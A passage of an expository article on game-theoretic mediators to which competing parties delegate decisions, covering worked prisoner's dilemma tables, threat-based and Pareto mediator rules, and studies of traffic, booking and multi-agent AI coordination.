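# Delegating decisions to a shared AI mediator when interests conflict

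## What it means to delegate to a shared mediator

In game theory, a mediator is a third party, possibly an algorithm, that acts for everyone who delegates a decision to it and for no one else. Several people or organisations, called principals, face a situation in which each one's result depends on what the others do. Each can act for itself or delegate its action to the same mediator. Their interests may conflict, so an action that helps one can harm another. Research on such arrangements began in the 2000s in mechanism design, which studies which rules lead self-interested parties to good collective outcomes. Later work trained mediators by trial and error and tested them on groups of AI agents.

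Navigation apps already come close to being shared mediators. When many drivers use the same app, its route choices make up much of the traffic. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who followed an app from zero to all in steps of ten percentage points. When every driver followed the app, cars used up to 14% fewer road segments than when none did. In heavy traffic, CO2 emissions were lower when a few drivers followed the app than when none did. Past a threshold that varied by city and service, the savings shrank, and in Rome the routes from Bing Maps eventually pushed emissions 9% above the level without any app. Tests on a simplified street grid suggested that crossing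 traffic was the cause. Emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route when there was one stream of cars, but the savings levelled off when two streams crossed in the middle. The services' algorithms are not public, and the researchers assume that each one optimises every request separately.

Restaurant booking has the same structure but harder limits, since a full restaurant turns people away. Clemence (2026) announced AI-assisted table booking for Google Search users in the UK in *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search*, so one system may now serve many diners who want the same tables. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give a formula for this problem in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*. If n diners reserve at a restaurant with room for c, and n is no larger than c, each gets the full value of the meal.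 If n is larger, each has a c/n chance of a seat, so the expected value is c/n times the full value.

Suppose 40 diners choose between two restaurants with 20 seats each, and every diner values a meal at the first at 1 and at the second at 0.8. If a platform sends each diner to their favourite, all 40 go to the first, where each has an expected value of 0.5 and the group gets a total of 20. If diners choose for themselves, crowding leads some to switch to the second restaurant. About 25 stay at the first, where the expected value is 20/25 = 0.8, the same as at the second, and the group gets 32. If the platform assigns 20 diners to each restaurant, the group gets 36 and every diner gets at least 0.8. But a diner assigned to the second restaurant could gain by trying the first instead, where a 20 in 21 chance of a seat is worth about 0.95.

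### The prisoner's dilemma

A game in the technical sense consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about in that outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small game in which individual and collective interests conflict. Two principals choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which cooperating lowers a principal's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the principal who picks the row.

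| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other principal does. If the other cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2; if the other defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. One action strictly dominates another when it yields a higher payoff against every choice the others could make. It weakly dominates the other when it never yields a lower payoff and yields a higher one in at least one case.

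A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Mutual defection is the only one here, but both principals would prefer mutual cooperation. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Social welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does, so two principals who each reason correctly about their own interest end up with the lowest total.

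### The mediated game

A mediated game adds the option to delegate to an original game. In McAleer and colleagues' definition, principal i submits a pair (sᵢ, dᵢ), where sᵢ is an action from the original game and dᵢ is 1 if the principal delegates and 0 if it does not. The mediator is a function that takes all the pairs and returns a final list of actions s′. It may replace a delegator's action with any other action open to that principal, but if dᵢ = 0, then s′ᵢ = sᵢ. Each principal then receives the payoff that the original game attaches to s′. The mediator adds no money or new actions, so every outcome it can reach was already possible in the original game.

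*Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) describes the simplest mediator for the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator cooperates for both principals if both delegate, and defects on behalf of the delegator if only one does. This rule does not depend on the action a delegator submits, so each principal has three distinct choices (cooperate, defect or delegate), and the mediated game is a three-by-three table.

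| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left are the original game. The mediator defects for a lone delegator, so delegating against a player who doesn't delegate earns the same as defecting, which is 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 if they defect. Against another delegator, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns only 1. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting. It strictly dominates cooperating, earning 3 rather than 2, 1 rather than 0, and 2 rather than 0 in the three columns.

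A principal can expect to gain from delegating even if it is unsure whether the other will delegate. If it puts probability p on the other delegating, its expected gain from delegating rather than defecting is p × (2 − 1) = p. This is positive if there is any chance that the other delegates, and zero otherwise. A mediated equilibrium is a rule under which delegating is each principal's best response when all the others delegate.

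It is essential that the mediator cooperates only when both principals delegate. If it also cooperated for a principal who delegated alone, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a defector would earn 3 against it. Under the rule, the mediator instead defects against a principal who stays out to exploit the other. The folk theorem, the classic result on cooperation in repeated games, relies on the same kind of conditional threat.

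Mutual defection remains a Nash equilibrium of the larger table. If the other principal is certain to defect, delegating and defecting both give a payoff of 1. Tewolde and colleagues point out that mediation generally makes the good outcome stable without eliminating the bad one. This matters little for two principals who both understand the table, since delegating cannot hurt and may help. It matters more when joining takes effort or when principals doubt that anyone else will join.

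An older definition, by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, lets principals send the mediator messages and gives the mediator one joint strategy for each possible group of senders. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) builds on a special case, the minimal mediator, which accepts a single message that amounts to "act for me". It cites Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that a minimal mediator can reproduce any mediated equilibrium, so richer messages add no new equilibria. It also cites their result that in symmetric games, where the principals have the same options and interchangeable positions, some mediated equilibrium always reaches the highest social welfare. This is not guaranteed in asymmetric games, and most real conflicts of interest are asymmetric.

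The submitted action matters again for the Pareto Mediator, which uses it to set the payoff it guarantees each delegator. Mediators also differ in what they can observe. The one in the table above needs to know only who has delegated. McAleer and colleagues also let theirs respond to outsiders' actions, as a booking platform can when it sees which restaurant tables are taken. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, 2007) classifies mediators for traffic and data networks by the information each one has. A better-informed mediator can adjust how it treats delegators to what outsiders do, which gives it more ways to reward joining or punish staying out.

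### Planners, advisers and separate agents

A central planner chooses everyone's action and compels obedience. It would order both principals to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and seat 20 diners in each place in the restaurant example. It can also impose outcomes that the principals would reject. McAleer and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a mediator with less power. First, a planner that misjudges people's preferences imposes its errors on all of them, whereas principals who are free to act for themselves can stop using a mediator that serves them badly. Second, a central planner gives attackers a single target.

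An adviser has less power than a mediator because it can recommend actions but cannot carry them out. Its recommendations work only if each recipient wants to follow them when the others follow theirs, a condition Robert Aumann named correlated equilibrium in 1974. Advice alone can still improve outcomes in some games, such as chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each may dare or swerve. If both swerve, each gets 6. If one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, both get 0. An adviser picks one of three combinations with equal probability (both swerve, or one or the other dares alone) and tells each driver only that driver's own part. A driver told to dare knows that the other has been told to swerve, so daring yields 7 and swerving 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, so swerving yields 4 on average and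 daring 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the equilibrium without an adviser where both randomise with the same probabilities.

The same adviser can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever a recommendation reveals about the other principal. Tewolde and colleagues set aside both recommendations and non-binding talk before the game because defection stays dominant under either. A mediator succeeds because a principal who delegates gives up the option of being told to cooperate and then defecting.

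Recommendations can work when following them causes the recipient little inconvenience. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report an experiment in which Google Maps steered drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments in each of ten US cities. The altered routing ran on alternate days over six months and changed the directions for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by around 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% on all affected roads, and drivers who did not use the app gained too. Google had chosen alternatives with similar travel times, so the average driver had no strong reason to ignore the directions. The experiment did not test how drivers would respond if the common good called for a route ten minutes longer. Arora and Kreidieh add that the leading navigation products still do not optimise routes for a whole network.

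When places are scarce, an adviser can keep its recommendations useful by limiting how many people receive each one. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied applications to New York City high schools, where a central algorithm matches students to programmes from ranked lists. In their simulations, recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student sharply cut acceptance rates, even for students whose officially estimated chance of admission had been at least 99%. They therefore capped the number of students who received each recommendation and tested the method in a randomised trial. Of 444 applicants who received recommendations, 16.4% ranked a recommended programme. Of 822 applicants in the control group, 10.5% ranked a programme that they would have been recommended. No recommended programme rejected a recipient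 who applied to it. The cap protects each applicant from the effects of advice given to others, and applicants still choose where to apply.

The remaining alternative is to give each principal its own AI agent. These agents face the same dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models, told to maximise their own points, almost always defected in one-shot games of this kind. Separate agents also fail at simple coordination, where nobody gains from the bad outcome. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each had to send a job to resource A, which could complete six, or resource B, which could complete two. After a shared report that A was working again, all nine agents chose A in each of 24 runs with one Haiku model. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed by switching to B, compared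 with a six-in-nine chance at A. The agents had identical instructions and could not see each other's choices. A single party choosing for all nine could have split the jobs between A and B and completed eight.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 77 scenarios, comparing one coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computation too small for all their jobs. With the model Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other and 7% for those that could not. Many agents never acted. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In shared food orders and bookings, one user's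 special request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view at the decisive moment in only 47% to 67% of cases.

Some of this gap closes without any central party. In a simulated clinic, firmer booking instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The users in these experiments could not opt out of the coordinator, so it was a small-scale planner. The comparison shows how much joint decision-making can add, but not whether users with competing jobs would have agreed to it.

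### What the arrangement assumes

The theory assumes that the mediator is reliable, follows a publicly known rule and controls the actions delegated to it, but has no power to compel anyone. Reliability means that the mediator does what its rule prescribes, an assumption that fails if its owner has interests of its own. A reliable third party can influence people's choices even without controlling their actions. Tennenholtz gives the example of two users choosing between a fast server, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4; sharing a server halves its value to each user. A third party promises to pay the first user 10 if both pick the fast server and the second user 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast server is then the first user's best choice whatever the second does, and the slow server is the second user's best choice whatever the first does. They choose different servers,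 so the third party never has to pay.

A third party that relies on payments can bring about an outcome at no cost only if that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not one, so the third party would have to pay each principal at least 1 every time both cooperated, to match the 3 available from defecting. A mediator that acts for the principals who delegate to it can achieve mutual cooperation without paying them, because it controls their actions.

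The mediator must actually control the actions of a principal who delegates to it. If the principal could delegate and then defect anyway, the mediator would only be an adviser. Ivanov and colleagues define delegation so that a principal may refuse to delegate but cannot delegate and then deviate. In their work on games with many steps, the principal can renew or withdraw its consent only at fixed intervals, and longer intervals give the mediator more scope to raise welfare.

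The rule must be public because a principal decides by comparing rows of the table, and it can fill in the bottom row only if it knows what the mediator will do in each case. Suppose both principals see a chance q that the mediator would cooperate for a lone delegator. Against an outsider, delegating now earns q less on average than defecting. Against a delegator, defecting earns 1 + 2q on average, so the advantage of delegating shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2q. Delegating is then better than defecting only if the other principal delegates with a probability above q/(1 − q). A q of 1/4 raises this threshold from zero to 1/3, and at a q of 1/2 delegating is never better, however likely the other is to delegate.

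Since the mediator cannot compel anyone, everything else depends on whether principals will join and whether they are safe if they do. A diner among the 40 whom the mediator would send to the second restaurant would get 0.8 there, but can expect 0.95 by staying out and booking the first, as long as the other 39 keep to the plan. The mediator could deter this by threatening to send all 39 to the first restaurant as well, but carrying out the threat would lower the expected payoff to 0.5 for both the outsider and every diner who had delegated.

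## Keeping people in by threatening those who stay out

The restaurant mediator can keep diners from staying out with a milder threat than sending everyone to the first restaurant. It can announce that if anyone stays out, it will seat the others as they would have seated themselves without a mediator, so that about 25 of the 40 diners end up at the first restaurant and 15 at the second. A diner who stays out can then expect only 0.8 at either restaurant, instead of 0.95 at the first. The mediator can also draw lots for the 20 seats at the first restaurant. Each diner then expects 0.9 from delegating, the average of 1 and 0.8, and so prefers to delegate as long as nobody can withdraw after the draw.

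Such a rule combines a plan for when everyone delegates with a response for when someone does not. Under a mild threat, the mediator plays a Nash equilibrium of the original game for the remaining delegators, as in the restaurant example. Under a harsh threat, it holds the principal who left to the lowest payoff that the others can force on that principal.

### The mild threat

Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mild threat can sustain any outcome t that every principal prefers to some Nash equilibrium e of the original game, meaning that uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(e) for every principal i, where uᵢ is i's payoff. If everyone delegates, the mediator plays t. If only some principals delegate, it plays each delegator's part of e.

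Suppose that everyone except i delegates. If i delegates too, it gets uᵢ(t). If i stays out, the mediator plays the others' parts of e, and i can get at most uᵢ(e) because e is a Nash equilibrium. Since uᵢ(e) is lower than uᵢ(t), i does better by delegating. The same argument applies to every principal, so full delegation is an equilibrium.

The proof holds however much a principal could gain by exploiting the others, because the others stop playing t as soon as that principal leaves. Ivanov and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets −5. If a mediator cooperates only when both principals delegate, a principal whose counterpart delegates gets 2 by delegating too and at most 0 by staying out. The gain from exploitation matters much more when principals rely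 on repetition instead. Suppose they play again with probability δ after each round, and all cooperation ends after the first defection. A principal then expects a total of 2/(1 − δ) from cooperating and 7 from defecting, all of it in the round before the punishment starts. Cooperation is stable only if δ is at least 5/7, whereas the mediator needs only a single round.

Tewolde and colleagues' theorem also covers the choice of mediator. Each principal proposes a mediator and approves as many proposals as it likes, and the proposal with the most approvals takes effect. Suppose each principal proposes and approves only the mediator described above, delegates to it if it wins, and plays its part of e if any other proposal wins. If another mediator wins, each principal expects everyone else to play e, so its own part of e is a best reply. If the intended mediator wins, delegating is best by the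 argument above. Every principal therefore wants the intended mediator to win and has no reason to approve another. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning they remain best responses at every point in the game, including points the principals never expect to reach.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to delegate, because delegating alone makes no difference. The mild threat also cannot sustain a plan that leaves any principal worse off than in the original equilibrium, e. A principal who does well in e can therefore block a plan that would raise the total payoff.

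### The harsh threat

A harsher response can keep such a principal in. The relevant floor is the principal's minimax value, the payoff it gets when the others do their worst and it replies as well as it can:

vᵢ = min over σ₋ᵢ of max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

Here σᵢ is principal i's strategy, which may be randomized, and σ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the worst one principal can do to the other is defect. The other replies by defecting and gets 1. Since mutual defection is also the Nash equilibrium, the mild and harsh threats are the same.

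Mild and harsh threats differ once principals can hurt each other by lowering their own payoffs. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a third action, punishing, which leaves the punisher with −2 and its target with −4 whether the target cooperates or defects. If both punish, each gets −6. Punishing always earns a principal less than defecting, so mutual defection remains the only Nash equilibrium, and a mild threat still leaves an outsider with 1. Under a harsh threat, the mediator has the remaining delegator punish, and the outsider gets −4.

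*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how much threats of this kind can achieve between two players. In any finite two-player game, conditional commitments can sustain every pair of payoffs that is both feasible and individually rational. A pair is feasible if some lottery over the game's outcomes produces it on average, and individually rational if it gives each player at least their minimax value. Commitments make these payoffs possible in a game played only once. Patient players can also reach them by repeating the game, a result that *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of the same work, traces to Aumann and Shapley in 1976 and Rubinstein in 1979.

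Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. Suppose two retailers each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem with a device space, in which each player i chooses a device dᵢ from a set Dᵢ, and a fixed response function R takes the pair (d₁, d₂) and returns an action for each player. A device therefore responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces. In the retail example, each advertisement would have to specify a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

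A device space is voluntary if each player can still play the original game without committing. For every action in the original game, the player must have a neutral device that takes this action whatever the other player chooses. The other player's device must respond the same way to all of these neutral devices, so its response can depend on the player's refusal to commit but not on which action the player chose instead.

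Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each can act in person or hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. Hiring a flexible lawyer weakly dominates every other choice, so both sides can hire one and settle. Hiring a tough lawyer is equivalent to being aggressive in person, and without that option the payoff table is the same as for the prisoner's dilemma mediator. Two separate agents can therefore achieve the same result as one shared mediator if each can reliably recognise which kind of agent the other is.

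### Why the theorem needs lotteries

In the divorce example, one combination of actions is better for both players than the original equilibrium. Some games have no such combination. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which each player either fights or relinquishes.

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is the best choice whatever the other player does, and it guarantees a player at least 2. No cell gives both players more than 2, but a fair coin toss between the top-right and bottom-left cells gives each 5 on average. Players could take turns if they met repeatedly, but in a single meeting they need a lottery that links their actions. If they randomize independently, they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. Their best option is then to each relinquish with probability 3/8, which gives each 3.125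 on average.

A trusted mediator can toss the coin itself. Kalai and colleagues show that two players without such a mediator can use a jointly controlled lottery, a random draw that neither can bias alone. In the simplest version, each player puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first player fights and the second relinquishes. If they differ, the players swap roles. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the other player submits. The same method would let principals use a mediator without trusting its random draws.

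The general proof extends this idea by having each player's device specify a lottery over the game's outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same lottery, the response function adds their numbers, drops any whole-number part and uses the remaining fraction to pick an outcome from the lottery. Otherwise, both players take their fallback actions. A player who wants to stay uncommitted names no lottery.

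In equilibrium, both players name the lottery with the desired payoffs and pick their numbers uniformly at random. Each randomizes its fallback action so as to hold the other to its minimax value. Neither can gain by choosing its number differently, because the other's random number makes every fraction equally likely. A player who names a different lottery triggers the fallback actions and gets at most its minimax value, which is no more than the desired lottery gives it.

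The fallback action sometimes has to be random too. In another of Kalai and colleagues' games, a trend setter wants its style to differ from a copier's, and the copier wants the styles to match. While both compete, the player who gets the outcome it wants receives 3 and the other receives 1. If the copier always falls back on style A, the trend setter would choose style B and get 3, so the fallback is no punishment. Picking a style at random holds the trend setter to 2 on average, provided the trend setter's device cannot read the result before choosing.

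The theorem extends to more than two players if those who remain can coordinate their punishment, which a mediator that controls all of them can always do. However, it allows a very large number of agreements, and an agreement works only if all the players choose the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and seller choosing from an estate agent's many contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect people to manage to choose the same agreement if they can talk beforehand. A mediator with a single public rule makes the choice for them, which gives whoever writes the rule considerable influence over who gets what.

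### Stable but unequal outcomes

A mediator in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma could use that influence to favour one principal. Suppose that when both delegate, it cooperates for both with probability 0.55, and cooperates for the first principal but defects for the second with probability 0.45. The first principal gets 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.1 on average, and the second gets 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.45. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that principal's behalf. The first principal still joins, because staying out yields only 1.

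The arrangement is stable even though the second principal takes almost all of the gain. The total of 3.55 is lower than the 4 available from mutual cooperation. The mediator could cooperate for both only half the time, which would give the first principal exactly 1 and the second 2.5. If it cooperated for both any less often, the first principal would leave. The first principal must also commit before the mediator draws the outcome, because it would withdraw if it learned that it was about to cooperate with a defector.

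Ivanov and colleagues call a mediator fair if each delegator can expect at least as much as it would get by acting on its own. The 1.1 and 2.45 split passes this test, so the test is a participation constraint and does not determine how principals should divide the gain.

Under a harsh threat, even the participation constraint offers little protection. In the game with the punishing action, a mediator could always cooperate for the first principal and defect for the second, giving them 0 and 3. Without a mediator, the first principal would have had 1. But once the second principal has delegated, the first gets at most −4 by staying out, so its best response is to join and accept 0. The arrangement is voluntary in Kalai and colleagues' sense, because the first principal can still act for itself. A mild threat rules this out, since every principal must get more from delegating than it would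 in the original equilibrium.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that a designer may want to offer a narrower set of commitments that would sustain only efficient outcomes, or only outcomes that meet some standard of fairness. The folk theorem does not supply such a standard, so the designer would have to choose one.

### How much welfare a mediator can recover

Threats can make many outcomes stable, but the outcome with the highest social welfare is not always among them. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues (2009), in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, measured the shortfall in games where each principal sends a job to one of several machines. A machine's delay never falls as its load rises, and all jobs on the same machine wait equally long. The social cost is the sum of all jobs' delays, weighted by job size. Davis and colleagues compared the lowest cost a central planner could achieve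 with the cost of the best mediated equilibrium.

Mediation can greatly reduce delay when the jobs are the same size. Suppose ten principals choose between two machines. The first always has a delay of 1.1. The second has no delay unless all ten jobs use it, in which case each waits 1. Every principal prefers the second machine whatever the others do, so all ten choose it and the total delay is 10. As in the prisoner's dilemma, advice cannot change this. A mediator can pick one job at random for the first machine and send the other nine to the second. The total delay falls to 1.1, and each principal expects to wait 0.11. If anyone stays out, the mediator sends every delegator to the second machine, and the outsider waits at least 1 wherever it goes. The threat is mild because the outsider does best by also using the second machine, which restores the original equilibrium.

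The same technique, choosing at random among the best arrangements, reaches the lowest possible cost in every game with jobs of equal size. This relies on Monderer and Tennenholtz's result for symmetric games. Jobs of different sizes are not interchangeable, so the mediator may not reach the lowest cost when sizes vary.

| Jobs and delays | Cost of the best mediated equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Equal jobs, any delays | Same as the planner's |
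| Two unequal jobs, delays proportional to load | Up to 1.207 times the planner's |
| Three or more unequal jobs, delays proportional to load | At most 2.618 times the planner's |
| Unequal jobs, any delays | Up to the total job size divided by the smallest job size, times the planner's |

The worst case for two unequal jobs has one job of size 1 and one of size 2.41. The delay on the fast machine equals its load, and the delay on the slow machine is 3.83 times its load. A planner would put the large job on the fast machine, where it would wait 2.41, and the small job on the slow one, where it would wait 3.83, for a weighted total of 9.66. But the owner of the small job can always use the fast machine, where the job would wait at most 3.41, even alongside the large job. No threat can make staying out worse than that, so the owner rejects the planner's arrangement.

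The mediator could compensate the small job by sometimes giving it the fast machine to itself and moving the large job to the slow one. This would have to happen about 15% of the time to bring the small job's average delay down to 3.41. But the large job waits so long on the slow machine that the weighted total would rise to 11.66, the same as when both jobs share the fast machine. The mediator would therefore save nothing, and the weighted total in the best mediated equilibrium is 1.207 times that of the planner's arrangement.

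For three or more unequal jobs with proportional delays, the bound of 2.618 comes from earlier work on the worst Nash equilibria. Davis and colleagues found no example worse than 1.207 and did not determine the true figure. When delays can take any form, the bound in the last row of the table also applies to the best Nash equilibrium. Some games reach this bound, and in those games a mediator does no better than the principals could by acting separately.

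The value of mediation also depends on how social cost is measured. If only the longest delay matters, some Nash equilibrium is as good as the planner's arrangement, because principals can start from that arrangement and move their jobs one at a time to machines they prefer without increasing the longest delay. If every job's delay counts equally regardless of the job's size, the gap between the best mediated equilibrium and the planner's arrangement can grow without limit as the number of jobs increases, even with proportional delays.

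### The Punishing Mediator when only some delegate

Davis and colleagues' figures assume that everyone delegates. Under a harsh threat, outcomes can be much worse when someone does not. McAleer and colleagues study this with a rule that they call the Punishing Mediator. As before, s is the list of actions that the principals submit and s′ is the list that the mediator returns. The mediator solves one of two optimisation problems:

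- If anyone stays out, it chooses s′ to minimise the sum of uᵢ(s′) over all outsiders i, with s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every outsider j.
- If everyone delegates, it chooses s′ to maximise the sum of uᵢ(s′) over all principals i.

The first problem leaves out the delegators' payoffs, so the mediator accepts any loss to them to do even slightly more harm to outsiders. In the restaurant example, sending all 40 diners to the first restaurant cuts the group's total from 36 to 20, below the 32 they would get without a mediator.

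Neither problem includes a participation constraint, so the threat does not always keep everyone in. In the game of fighting and relinquishing, the highest total payoff is 10, which requires one player to relinquish. If the mediator always picks the same player to relinquish, that player gets 0 by delegating and 2 by staying out and fighting, so it will leave. A mediator that chose by coin toss could keep both players in, with each getting 5 on average.

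The Punishing Mediator also responds to outsiders' actions, which Kalai and colleagues' definition of a voluntary device space does not allow. This makes its punishments harsher in some games. For example, a copier who has to guess the trend setter's style can hold the trend setter to an average payoff of 2, but a mediator that acts for the copier and sees the style can match it every time, leaving the trend setter with 1.

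The downside of partial delegation is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma with the punishing action. The table gives one principal's payoff under a mild threat and a harsh one, depending on what the other principal does.

| | Mild threat, other delegates | Mild threat, other defects | Harsh threat, other delegates | Harsh threat, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
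| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

A principal who delegates alone gets −2 because the mediator's punishment of the other principal also hurts the one who delegated. Suppose the other principal delegates with probability q and otherwise defects. Under the harsh threat, delegating yields 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 on average, and defecting yields −4q + (1 − q) = 1 − 5q, so delegating is better only when q is above 1/3. Under the mild threat, delegating is better if there is any chance that the other principal will delegate, as in the game without punishment.

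A harsh threat gives principals a stronger reason to delegate than a mild one when they are confident that others will. If q is 1, delegating is better than defecting by 6 under the harsh threat and by 1 under the mild one. If q is 0, delegating is worse by 3 under the harsh threat and makes no difference under the mild one. The harsh threat therefore makes it harder to escape the equilibrium in which nobody delegates.

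Even principals who are right to delegate may wish the mediator did not exist. When q is 1/2, delegating yields 0 and defecting yields −1.5, but without a mediator, mutual defection would have given each principal 1. Delegating yields more than 1 only if q is above 3/4. If both principals independently delegate with probability q and otherwise defect, their expected total is 18q² − 16q + 2, which exceeds the total of 2 from mutual defection only if q is above 8/9.

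Full delegation becomes less likely as the number of principals grows. If ten principals each stay out one time in ten, at least one of them is out about 65% of the time, and the mediator punishes each time. McAleer and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem while principals are still learning, since they have to try staying out to learn how it affects their payoffs. Each trial also lowers the payoffs of those who delegated. In many of the researchers' simulations, the learning agents largely stopped delegating to the Punishing Mediator.

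## The Pareto Mediator: no delegator worse off than under the declared actions

McAleer and colleagues designed the Pareto Mediator to make no threats, so that delegators don't lose payoff by punishing outsiders. Each delegator declares an action from the original game. The mediator then looks for a combination of actions that raises the delegators' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the declared actions.

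### How the mediator chooses

Once every principal i has submitted an action sᵢ and chosen whether to delegate, the mediator follows four steps:

1. It calculates the payoff uᵢ(s) that each principal would get if everyone carried out the submitted actions.
2. If fewer than two principals have delegated, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise it holds the outsiders' actions fixed, goes through the possible combinations of actions for the delegators, and discards any that would give some delegator i less than uᵢ(s).
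4. From the remaining combinations, it picks the one with the highest total payoff for the delegators.

If D is the set of delegators, steps 3 and 4 amount to a constrained maximisation:

maximise the sum of uᵢ(s′) over all i in D, subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every i in D and s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every outsider j

The problem always has a solution, because the declared actions satisfy the constraints. Outsiders' payoffs do not appear in the problem, so the mediator neither protects outsiders nor tries to harm them. McAleer and colleagues measure welfare by the sum of the delegators' payoffs but note that another measure could be used.

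In the restaurant example, suppose all 40 diners delegate and declare the first restaurant. Each is then guaranteed only 0.5, so the mediator can seat 20 diners in each restaurant and raise the total from 20 to 36.

The guarantee can also block an improvement. If 24 diners declare the first restaurant and 16 declare the second, each of the 24 is guaranteed 20/24, or about 0.83. The mediator cannot move any of them to the second restaurant because a meal there is worth only 0.8, so four diners get no table and the total stays at 32.8. If one more diner declared the first restaurant, the guarantee would fall to 0.8 and the mediator could reach 36 again.

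A lottery would get around this. If the 24 diners drew lots for the 20 seats and the losers went to the second restaurant, each would get about 0.97 on average. But the Pareto Mediator returns a single list of actions, which must satisfy every delegator's guarantee. For the same reason, it cannot help two delegators who both declare "fight" in Kalai and colleagues' game of fighting and relinquishing, where only a lottery makes both better off.

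### The prisoner's dilemma with declared actions

Each principal in the prisoner's dilemma now has four choices, since it can cooperate (C) or defect (D), either alone (−) or as a delegator (+).

| | C− | D− | C+ | D+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C−** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D−** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **C+** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D+** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The mediator changes the outcome in only one of the 16 cells, the one where both principals delegate and declare defection. It cooperates for both of them instead, because mutual cooperation gives each principal 2, while the declared actions would give each 1.

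If one delegator declares cooperation and the other declares defection, their declared payoffs are 0 and 3. Mutual cooperation would raise the total from 3 to 4, but it would cut the second delegator's payoff from 3 to 2, so the mediator plays the actions as declared. A delegator who declares cooperation can therefore still be exploited, because the mediator guarantees it only the payoff it would get under the declared actions, which here is 0.

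Delegating and declaring defection strictly dominates cooperating, whether directly or through the mediator, and weakly dominates defecting without delegating. If both principals delegate and declare defection, neither can gain by switching. Mutual defection without delegation also remains an equilibrium, as it does with the simpler mediator that Tennenholtz describes.

### Two principals lose nothing by delegating

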